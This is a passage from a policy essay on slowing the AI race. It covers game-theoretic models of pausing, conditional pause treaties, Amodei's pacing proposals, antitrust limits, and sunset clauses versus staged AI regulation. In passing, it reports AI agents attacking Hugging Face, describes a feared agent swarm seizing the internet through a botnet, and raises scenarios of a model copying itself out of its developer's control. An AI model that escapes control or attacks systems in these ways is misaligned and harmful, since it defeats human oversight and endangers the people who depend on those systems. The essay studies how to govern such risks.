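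Which game AI developers are playing depends on how much they think winning is worth. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two players. The model has four parameters: the gap in capabilities, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize to win. Under some conditions, both players would rather pause but fear that the other will exploit them, as in the assurance game. Under others, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. The larger the winner's advantage, the fewer the conditions under which any agreement is rational. In this model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, but cutting its chip supply does not have this effect. If that is right, showing a rival evidence of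 the danger may do more to bring about an agreement than export controls.

Some companies' promises already depend on what rivals do, but they allow weaker safeguards rather than requiring stronger ones. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's policy had a similar clause from October 2024. If several companies have such clauses, one careless release could free all of them from their promises.

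### When nobody knows where the danger begins

A shared danger can make cooperation easier, because anyone who helps cause a catastrophe also suffers from it. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this in laboratory games modelled on climate change. Players decided how much of their own money to contribute to a common effort, and everyone lost heavily if the total fell short of a threshold. Groups tended to cooperate when they knew the threshold. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) reports that contributions collapsed when groups did not know it, even among players who wanted the cooperative outcome and understood the stakes.

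An example with invented numbers shows why. Ten players will each lose 15 units if their contributions total less than 100. If the others have contributed 99, a player who contributes the last unit gives up 1 and avoids losing 15. But if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere within a range of 100 units, an extra unit reduces the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which saves the contributor 0.15 on average. The ten players together save 1.5, so the contribution benefits the group even though the contributor ends up worse off.

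If W is the width of the range, contributing is worthwhile for an individual only when:

15/W > 1, or W < 15

Knowing the threshold approximately can therefore be enough for cooperation. In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg found that players often cooperated when the uncertainty was small, but almost always failed to when it was large.

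AI developers are on the wrong side of that line, since nobody knows at what level of capability a catastrophe becomes likely. Better evaluations could help them cooperate as well as improve each company's own decisions. Developers could also agree on a precise trigger, such as a test score, without knowing exactly where the danger begins. But crossing the trigger does no damage in itself, so the agreement deters nobody unless the other developers respond. The collapse in the experiments is more a warning about AI than a forecast, because laboratory players risk modest sums, while AI companies deal with one another for years and can watch what their rivals release.

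### The coordination gap

Mengesha argues that companies' safety frameworks concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how organisations would respond together if prevention failed. Each framework has its own triggers, but other companies, cloud providers and governments cannot see how a company would act on a warning. No framework has an explicit trigger for some cases that fall between the categories, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but cannot improve itself. The people responsible would have to discuss such a case for the first time during the crisis.

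Companies have little reason to fix this on their own. Everyone benefits from better coordination, while the costs fall on whoever slows down or keeps staff and equipment in reserve. Vague plans also preserve a company's bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then each file an if-then plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Exercises and real incidents would lead to new scenarios. Other fields have similar arrangements. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain disease outbreaks within set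 times, and nuclear authorities share a scale for classifying accidents.

A company with a good plan could receive lighter regulation, access to public computing power or eligibility for government contracts. A company could also post a bond, a sum of money it would lose if it failed to act when its declared trigger was met. The bond would add the penalty that is missing from the prisoner's dilemma. But a company that writes its own trigger can choose one it never expects to meet, so the authority would have to judge the trigger before accepting the bond.

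Mengesha admits that organisations might file plans they cannot or will not carry out, and that others might mistake a filed plan for real preparation. A registry also cannot guarantee compliance without enforcement. He replies that starting with an imperfect registry now is better than waiting for a perfect one, and that a single country, or two allies such as the United States and the United Kingdom, could start one. A basic version needs only scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises. Even this modest proposal would give each participant a better estimate of p, which players in the assurance game lack.

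### Proposals for a joint trigger

Other proposals would have companies or countries respond to the same trigger. They differ in how much of the agreement they specify.

| Proposal | Condition | Who would verify it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (2024) | AI comes too close to escaping human control | Public AI safety institutes judge the danger; countries check one another | No penalty in the published outline |
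| "Pacing the Frontier" letter (July 2026) | None yet | Tools still to be developed | None yet |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators (September 2026) | None; access is continuous | METR and similar organisations | A published finding |
| Amodei's coordination among democracies | Common standards and limits, still to be agreed | Embedded evaluators | Depends on future regulation |
| Amodei's global coordination | Varies with the level of agreement | Possibly a global standards body for testing | None agreed |
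| "Plan A" (2026) | The United States and China agree to pause | Inspectors and chip registers | Either country can halt the chips |

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in late 2024. Its signatories, which would include at least the United States and China, would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Government AI safety institutes would decide what counted as too close. The treaty would not affect existing models or specialised systems, such as those for climate modelling. A developer could continue with a more general system if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below a limit such as 0.002 percent a year.

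That limit is hard to apply because confirming it from experience alone would take about 150,000 years, by the calculation used earlier for accident probabilities. The regulator would therefore have to rely on theory and expert judgement. The nonprofit expects signatories to verify one another's compliance out of self-interest, but critics have asked how. One critic also described the plan as racing to the brink and hoping to stop there. A buffer would partly answer this objection, but only if the institutes could measure how far away the brink was.

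The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026), calls only for tools to slow automated AI research and leaves open when to use them. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatories shortly after publication and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. He praises the letter for separating preparation from the decision to slow down, since people could sign without agreeing that it was time to act. The drawback of leaving that decision open is that nobody has promised to do anything once the tools exist.

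### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, but that he changed his mind after AI began to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean slower progress, with time for safeguards and outside checks, without halting training.

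Amodei's plan begins with the embedded evaluators already discussed. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But* Who *Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison with banking, because bank inspectors are effective only when backed by government penalties. An evaluator who finds a breach can publish it, but in the prisoner's dilemma this deters the company only if losing trust hurts it more than continuing the breach helps it.

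The next step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, suggests one possible rule, under which a model that can exploit software vulnerabilities at a certain success rate would need specified safety certifications before further development or release. Companies could also limit training compute, the kinds of training they run, or the use of AI to improve AI. OpenAI's later proposal to use perplexity as a shared measure belongs to this step.

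Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists four levels, from the most to the least feasible:

- a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons;
- tests before release, possibly through a global standards body;
- a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself;
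- a substantial limit on the overall rate of development, or even a pause.

Amodei does not want American companies to slow down by more than their lead over China. With a six-month lead, they could stop for six months, or work at half speed for a year, before a Chinese rival at full speed caught up. The extra year or two he hopes for would need a lead about as long, unless Chinese developers also slowed down. The Indian Express reports that he wants to widen the lead over three to five years, partly through restrictions on chip exports, to create more room for negotiation. But he also fears severe damage within a year, so the wider lead could come too late.

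### Checking a limit across borders

Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering routine questions. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. By the same logic, an AI treaty should begin with what inspectors can see, such as chips and large data centres, and avoid limits on the speed of research until someone can measure it.

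The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, takes this approach in its "Plan A". Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* reports that the United States and China would pause frontier development for a couple of years while they built safeguards. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes how compliance would be verified. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with their governments and accept inspections, and data centres that train AI would publish the size of their training runs. Eventually, software on the chips would let either country halt the chips' work at any time.

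A halt of this kind would remove most of the gain from continuing alone, so the agreement would depend much less on trust. It would also give each government power over the other's economy, which either might use in an unrelated dispute. Semafor likens the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set politics and greed aside. Even so, the plan is the only proposal in the table that specifies a strong and immediate consequence for cheating.

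### How rivals and governments responded

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei's competitors endorsed his essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right", and Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details needed work. The Los Angeles Times reports that Altman also said OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, saying that if they didn't, people would know they only wanted favourable regulation.

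These endorsements gave each company more reason to expect the others to cooperate, but only on the general idea. Nobody had yet agreed on a level of capability, a pace or a penalty. Il Foglio observes that a promise of embedded evaluators binds the company that makes it, while common limits and a global agreement would also bind its competitors. A company leading the race could support such limits for selfish reasons.

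President Trump rejected a slowdown. He called fear of AI a "hoax", according to the New Indian Express, and said "whoever wins AI wins". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. In the game, both remarks imply a very large gain from continuing alone, so a promise without enforcement is unlikely to hold. China's initial reaction was hostile too. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. That reading was easy to reach because Amodei was asking China to cooperate while supporting chip restrictions meant to hold it back.

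On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation that would cover companies unwilling to cooperate voluntarily. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that, besides the power to block models described earlier, the law might make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successor. Such a law would solve the problem of trust between American companies but not between countries. Representative Greg Casar considers Amodei's proposal too weak and, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed banning superintelligent AI.

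### The antitrust obstacle

American companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, much like a deal between manufacturers to produce fewer goods.

The outcome would depend largely on which of two tests the court applied. Some agreements are illegal "per se", whatever their actual effects on the market. If a court saw a pacing agreement as a bare restriction on output, a safety justification would be unlikely to save it. Under the "rule of reason", the court would weigh the agreement's benefits to competition against its harm. Companies would face less legal risk if they researched safety jointly but set their development timetables independently. Existing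 law gives only partial protection to joint research, and a joint trigger requiring every company to stop would go well beyond research.

Amodei therefore wants government mediation or a waiver of antitrust restrictions. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies are resisting and asking whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to a few powerful companies in one country setting the rules for everyone. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the resulting burdens would keep out new competitors.

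These critics have a point, since companies allowed to limit progress jointly could also use their meetings to protect profits. A government could reduce this danger by setting the trigger itself, after public consultation, and requiring each company to obey it separately, so the companies would not need to negotiate a limit with one another. Embedded evaluators do not require a waiver either, because each company can admit them on its own.

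### A promise that may never come due

If every developer promises to stop only when all the others stop, they can all keep their promises and continue forever. One reluctant company or country is enough to let all the others continue. The promise may even help a developer avoid criticism by blaming its rivals for its own failure to slow down.

Defenders reply that such promises show who is willing to stop, and that they make a later agreement easier to reach. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that the United States offer China a mutual pause now and work on a framework that both could use after a warning shot, an incident serious enough to change governments' minds. The two countries could agree in advance on a red line that would start the pause and green lines that would end it. After a warning shot, they would only have to decide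 whether to use the framework, because the design and much of the verification would already be in place.

A conditional promise also protects whoever makes it. In the assurance game, a developer that signs a binding agreement to pause if its rival signs too gets 4 if the rival signs and 2 otherwise. Refusing to sign guarantees only 2, so the developer loses nothing by signing, however little it trusts its rival. For the same reason, a signature is weak evidence of willingness to pause, since a company that expects the agreement to fail can sign for the publicity. The evidence is stronger if the company also takes on a burden, such as paying for verification or opening its data centres to inspectors.

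Developers can also make the promise more likely to take effect by requiring fewer participants. A pause might begin once every company whose models were within six months of the most capable one had agreed, so that a competitor further behind could not block it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he would not, then he has some objections to a pause that coordination could not remove.

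Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, disputes the common assumption that companies will agree to a conditional pause more readily than to an immediate one. A conditional promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, and companies seldom do this. He proposes that one company pause training first, on terms that suit its own teams, and resume if the others do not follow. During the pause, its staff would work on safety and existing products.

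The game suggests that this gamble can be worthwhile even if the rival will probably not join. Suppose the company pauses alone for a tenth of the period covered by the payoffs, then resumes unless the rival joins for the rest. If q is the probability that the rival joins, the company's expected payoff is 1.8 + 1.8q, compared with 2 if both had continued throughout. The trial pause is therefore worthwhile if q is above 11 percent, much less than the two-thirds needed for a pause that the company cannot reverse. This assumes that the company can resume without lasting damage to its position and that the original payoffs apply, because a rival that gets 5 by continuing alone will not join.

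## Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

A rule with a sunset clause lapses on a set date unless someone renews it, so officials have until then to gather evidence about how well it works. An ordinary law stays in force until a majority repeals it. A sunset clause takes effect even if nobody acts, unlike a promise to pause if rivals pause.

Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze (2022) distinguish laws that expire automatically from laws whose expiry also depends on a decision by the legislature. Many governments put sunset clauses in their COVID-19 laws, mainly to ensure that restrictions lasted no longer than necessary.

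A review clause is weaker than a sunset clause because it only requires a report by a certain date. Whatever the report concludes, the rule continues unchanged unless legislators act. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses, and to evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. California's SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year from 2027.

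American states often combine a review with a sunset. The Mercatus Center (2015) explains that legislative staff or state auditors usually examine a law or regulatory board before it expires, typically every four to twelve years. The reviewers then recommend ending it, changing it or leaving it alone.

### When a sunset beats a permanent rule

Suppose a new rule is equally likely to turn out right or wrong. If the rule is permanent, legislators always keep it when it is right, but repeal it only 20 percent of the time when it is wrong. If it has a sunset clause, they renew it 70 percent of the time when it is right and 20 percent of the time when it is wrong.

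| Outcome | Permanent rule | Rule with a sunset |
|---|---|---|
| A right rule is lost | 0% | 15% |
| A wrong rule stays | 40% | 10% |

Let R be the cost of losing a right rule and W the cost of keeping a wrong one. The sunset is better when:

0.15R + 0.10W < 0.40W, or R < 2W

The sunset is therefore better only if losing a right rule costs less than twice as much as keeping a wrong one. More generally, let r be the probability that the rule is right, d the chance that legislators repeal a wrong permanent rule, and a and b the chances that they renew a right and a wrong rule. The sunset is better when:

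R/W < ((1 − r)/r) × (1 − d − b)/(1 − a)

| Change to the example | Sunset is better if R is less than |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × W |
| The rule is right 80% of the time | 0.5 × W |
| Repeal of a wrong rule passes 50% of the time | 1 × W |
| Legislators renew right and wrong rules alike, 70% of the time | 0.33 × W |
| Gridlock halves both chances of renewal | 1.1 × W |
| Good evidence raises renewal of right rules to 90% and cuts that of wrong ones to 10% | 7 × W |

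Whether a sunset clause is worthwhile depends most on the quality of the evidence. If legislators cannot tell good rules from bad ones, a sunset is worthwhile only when losing a good rule would do little harm. Repeated deadlines make that loss more likely. A good rule with a 70 percent chance of renewal each time has a 34 percent chance of surviving three renewals.

Letting a rule that keeps terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons lapse while it is still needed could do many times more harm than keeping it too long, so a permanent rule with a review clause is safer. A burdensome reporting duty of uncertain value is a better candidate for a sunset clause, and one law can contain both kinds of provision.

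### American surveillance powers

After the attacks of September 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act gave investigators new surveillance powers. Congress set many of them to expire because it expected that nobody would otherwise question them. In 2006 it made most of these powers permanent. It kept renewing the others, along with a related power from 2004, until the last three lapsed in March 2020. Both chambers voted for renewal by large majorities, the House by 278 to 136 before the lapse and the Senate by 80 to 16 in May, when it passed its own version. But President Trump threatened a veto, and the two chambers never agreed on a final text.

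Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has had a similar history. Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026) explains that this 2008 provision lets spy agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant, including messages from Americans in contact with them. In 2024 a House amendment that would have required a warrant to search for Americans' messages failed on a 212–212 tie. The Senate considered the same change when Section 702 was hours from expiring. Leaders urged senators to oppose every amendment, and the Senate rejected the warrant requirement by 50 votes to 42.

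In *With the Passage of RISAA, FISA 702 Reform Has Been Delayed* (EIN Presswire), the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that many senators voted against the warrant amendment to avoid a lapse in Section 702, not because they opposed warrants. The group supported the amendment, so it has an interest in this reading, but the deadline did give opponents an extra argument. House leaders also had to accept a sunset of only two years to pass the renewal.

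In June 2026 Congress let Section 702 lapse, the first missed deadline in nearly two decades, Shutt reports in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*. Negotiations had stopped after Trump chose Bill Pulte, who had no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to support an extension while he held the post. Renewal thus depended partly on a personnel dispute that had no bearing on whether the law worked.

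The lapse has had little practical effect so far, because the law allows collection to continue under existing court orders until March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. Such a grace period prevents a sudden gap but reduces the pressure to decide, and Congress had still not renewed the power in November.

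*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal of a temporary policy depends less on the policy itself than on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would take effect if it lapsed. If they can, they have little reason to compromise.

### Whether legislators use the evidence

In one of the first systematic studies of temporary legislation, Gersen (2007) favoured using it to respond to newly recognised risks because legislators can correct early mistakes once they know more. Kysar (2011) disagreed, arguing that sunset provisions tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Both could be right, since a deadline gives legislators an occasion to use evidence but does not make anyone collect, publish or read it.

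The debate over renewing Section 702 shows how lawmakers can lack the evidence they need for a scheduled review. In March 2026 the court that oversees the programme criticised the FBI's search filters, according to press reports. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the government had to release the ruling or a summary by 13 September, but had released neither by late October. Two senators accused the administration of trying to secure a renewal while keeping Congress and the public uninformed. Some earlier evidence did affect the renewal bill that the House passed in April and the Senate declined to take up. The bill would have required FBI attorneys to approve searches for Americans' information and intelligence officials to review every search monthly.

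Even evidence that arrives in time for a scheduled review may not show whether a rule worked. An experimental regulation applies a rule temporarily, often to a limited group or area, so that officials can observe its effects. Ranchordás (2021), in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes*, argues that many such experiments are too badly designed to show whether the rule caused the results. If a state required safety audits of AI models for three years and serious incidents fell, the audits might have caused the decline, but so might improvements in the models. Legislators could learn more by choosing the measure of success beforehand and comparing audited developers with similar ones that faced no audits. However, few developers train the most capable models, so the comparison group would be very small.

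Evidence from American states suggests that sunsets can work if demanding conditions are met. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a study he co-wrote, which associated sunsets for government agencies with the most consistent economic gains, though the gains varied considerably between states. Sunsets for individual rules helped only when legislators scrutinised the rules seriously and let them lapse unless they voted to keep them. Without a credible threat of expiry, Quandt writes, sunset dates become "symbolic deadlines". States that run serious reviews may also govern better in other ways, so the sunsets may not have caused all of the gains.

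Another study by the Mercatus Center concludes that state legislatures use sunset reviews mainly as a bargaining tool to gain influence over agencies that know more than they do. The reviews can be useful even if the legislature never ends an agency, because an agency that fears expiry has a reason to answer questions. A legislature could use an AI regulator's sunset clause in the same way, though companies that wanted a weaker regulator could also use the deadline to demand concessions.

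Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) found that temporary laws had grown from 3.5 percent of new laws in the first term of Israel's parliament to 15.4 percent in its nineteenth, and that most of the temporary laws he studied had expired. But a count of expired laws does not show which rules were wrong, so it cannot supply the most important numbers in the worked example.

In *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation*, Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019) object to legislators using an expiry date merely to win over opponents of a bill. Their objection is strongest when nobody plans to gather evidence, because the date then only postpones the argument. If legislators do plan to gather evidence, a temporary rule can be a reasonable compromise between people who disagree about what its effects will be.

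### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. Supporters wanted to spare companies conflicting state rules, while opponents objected that Congress had no comparable federal protections to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A later attempt to add a ban to the annual defence bill also failed.

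The ban was itself temporary, since states would have regained their powers after a decade even if Congress did nothing. But a ten-year term was so long that it kept little of the benefit of a sunset. OpenAI did not yet exist ten years before the Senate vote. Congress could have lifted the ban sooner, but only by overcoming the inertia that a sunset is supposed to avoid.

The ban would also have reduced the evidence available at the end of the term, because nobody can compare the results of different state rules if states cannot enforce them. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts 159 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and 109 in the first half of 2026. Many have little to do with catastrophic risk, and the count does not measure their quality, but researchers can study them.

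### AI laws with expiry dates

Utah's 2024 AI law, which among other things required some businesses to disclose that customers were dealing with AI, had a sunset clause that would have ended it in May 2025. Legislators extended the law to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duties in the same session. Supporters of sunset clauses hope for this pattern, although a revision alone does not show that legislators learned from the law's first year.

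U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that for three years the act would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) said the expiry date would force Congress to remain engaged.

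According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft's federal transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years, along with its preemption of state laws. Independent auditors would have checked large frontier developers every six months, so Congress could have had about six rounds of audits before the deadline. Both sides would have lost something if Congress failed to act, since developers would have faced new state laws and supporters of regulation would have lost the federal audits. But states would have needed time to pass those laws, so a lapse could have left a period with fewer protections than before.

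Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. At a panel in December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, criticised the bill's three-year limit on state laws. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Trahan had proposed in November that stronger state laws should stay in force. Under that proposal, states could correct a federal rule that turned out too weak without waiting for it to expire, so the expiry date would matter less.

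The Congress that decides on renewal may also have different aims from the one that set the sunset date. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, only months after the two bills appeared.

Colorado's experience casts doubt on the idea that permanent AI laws are hard to change. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it two years later with one that relies mainly on notices to consumers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center's complaint that the replacement removes "many important safety and testing requirements". People disagree about whether the original law was a mistake, but the state did not need a sunset clause to undo it. Where companies lobby hard for repeal, the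 20 percent chance in the worked example may be too low, and the case for a sunset is weaker.

### Choosing between a date and evidence

An expiry date is easy to check, but legislators have to choose it without knowing how fast AI will change. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows 512-fold in three years, compared with about 35-fold if it doubles every seven months. By the end of the term, the technology could be very different, or the rule could still fit it fairly well. A shorter term reduces the risk of an outdated rule, but it leaves less time to gather evidence and puts sound rules through more renewal votes.

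A rule could also end only when evidence shows that it has failed. Suppose the rule in the worked example continues unless an independent body publishes such a finding, and the body ends 60 percent of wrong rules and 5 percent of right ones. A wrong rule then stays in 20 percent of all cases, and a right one is lost in 2.5 percent.

| Cost of losing a right rule | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.8 × W | Sunset on a fixed date |
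| Between 0.8 × W and 8 × W | Expiry based on evidence |
| More than 8 × W | Permanent rule |

Evidence-based expiry works well in a wide range of cases because the rule stays in force if nobody acts, and a wrong rule can end without legislators having to agree. This depends on the body that judges the evidence being competent and independent. If companies control most of the evidence, they can choose to release evidence that makes the rule look unnecessary.

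The condition for ending a safety rule would be better tied to the underlying danger than to a lack of incidents, since five years without a serious incident could mean that the rule had worked. For example, the rule could end if trials showed that novices with access to unrestricted models did no better at difficult laboratory work than novices without it. The trials would have to cover the latest models, since an older result could become outdated within months.

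Companies also need to know whether a rule is in force. *A Framework for Conditional Sunset Clauses* (Gangur, 2025) classifies such clauses mainly by how much legal certainty they provide. A rule that ends when a named agency publishes a finding is fairly clear, but one that ends when AI "no longer poses a serious risk" would invite lawsuits over whether it had already ended.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) suggests that open-ended standards, which let regulators respond to whatever they learn, may be preferable to rules that specify in advance what evidence is required for action. Such standards would help when a danger appears that nobody had listed. But they would also let regulators postpone awkward decisions, and companies could not predict when the rules would change.

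Legislators can avoid some of this difficulty by using evidence to bring a review forward instead of ending the rule directly. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its top adaptability score only to countries whose review process includes triggers based on specific technological advances. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which draws on aviation certification, recommends that each AI governance document list the events that would make it invalid, set a deadline for checking it even if none of them occur, and name the person responsible for starting the check. An unexpected jump in capability would then lead to an early review, and the deadline would still require a review if progress were slow.

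The legislature still has to decide what happens if the review ends in deadlock. For a rule against catastrophic harm, it could keep the core protections in force and let only the more burdensome reporting duties lapse. It could let a ban on state laws expire, so that states could act on dangers that Congress had not addressed.

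## Regulation in stages

Staged regulation works in the opposite direction to a sunset clause, since legislators start with light duties and add heavier ones later.

In the usual sequence, developers first publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the government hires people who can understand the plans and reports. The government then imposes duties that apply only to the most capable systems, such as mandatory tests and audits. Finally, if the evidence warrants it, the government may require companies to get permission before they train or release a model, or prohibit some models altogether.

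Regulation can move from one stage to the next on a date set in law, when a condition is found to hold, or when an official decides that it should. A fixed date is predictable but doesn't depend on what happens in the meantime. A condition ties the move to evidence, but people can dispute whether it has been met. An official can consider evidence that nobody foresaw, but can also put off an unpopular decision.

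| Step | Typical duties | What usually starts it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and capacity | Published safety plans, incident reports, government hiring | A date | New York's RAISE Act |
| Duties for the most capable systems | Tests, audits, protection of model weights | A date, then a threshold for each model | EU rules for models with systemic risk |
| Permission or prohibition | Approval before training or release, or a ban | An official's decision, based on a finding | Amodei's proposed power to block models |

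Amodei outlined a staged plan in June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and thought more aggressive regulation might be needed if AI became a greater threat.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make a detailed case for starting with information and capacity. They work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, and advise governments to avoid overregulation in the short term while building the ability to regulate competently if this becomes necessary. Their argument has four assumptions:

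- There is a real possibility that transformative AI, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, will arrive within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to govern them.
- A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
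- The institutions needed to govern it take years to build, so society cannot wait until the technology exists.

A preview version of Winter and Bullock's essay also assumed that the benefits of transformative AI would probably outweigh its risks. They left this assumption out of the published essay, which makes the argument easier for pessimists to accept. They still favour a similar rule of thumb, that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run.

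The measures they want now begin with transparency and reporting rules. Transparency rules make companies publish their safety plans so that academics and campaigners can examine them. Reporting rules make companies send more sensitive details to a government agency. Winter and Bullock describe the burden as tiny. A reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

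Once these rules are in place, auditors would check whether a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it. Winter and Bullock also want federal protection for employees who report serious dangers, even if their employer has broken no law. For example, a company could probably have legally released a model that finds software vulnerabilities as well as Claude Mythos Preview does, without warning anyone.

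Other measures would build the government's own abilities. Officials would test models, share results with allies and encourage better protection of model weights. They would also need to recruit experts, who can earn far more at AI companies. Bullock (2026) points to the UK's AI Security Institute, which receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart. He also advises against overriding state AI rules too early with broad federal laws.

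Winter and Bullock's proposal is "radical" in how much it would spend. They argue that governments should accept almost any financial cost, because even a 5 percent chance of improving such an important transition would justify a measure. This reasoning shows that preparation deserves a large budget, but it does not help a government choose between two measures that both meet that threshold. Expert staff and political attention also remain scarce however much money is available.

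Winter and Bullock would defer strict rules, such as a ban on AI research or a licensing system that allows only models already proven safe, partly because governments have often misjudged new technologies. In 1992, for example, the United States passed a law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They also fear that restrictions in democracies would leave authoritarian countries to continue the research.

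### Who benefits, and when to act

Radical optionality is convenient for AI companies because they accept light duties now and face expensive rules only if later evidence supports them, and the companies partly control that evidence. Winter and Bullock reply that preparation serves the public too, since an unprepared government could regulate harshly and incompetently in a crisis. They also argue that people who want stricter rules should support these measures in the meantime, because far more sweeping ones have no realistic chance of becoming law soon. This second argument was stronger in April 2026 than in November, when the head of a leading developer asked Congress to let the government block models.

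Libertarians have the opposite worry, that agencies given new powers will use them on imagined problems. Bullock compares this to handing the government a hammer and trusting agencies not to start "hallucinating nails". He cannot promise that nobody will abuse the powers, but he expects companies to prefer competent, targeted regulation if the public ever demands action.

Bullock also concedes that people may disagree about when AI has become advanced enough to need stricter regulation. This is the strategy's main weakness. Preparation shortens the lead time but does little to make action more reliable, because it does not commit anyone to act. Winter and Bullock do suggest if-then rules as one way to make regulation flexible. A government that built the capacity and also published such rules would leave less to the judgement of whoever was in office.

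### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties begin in stages.

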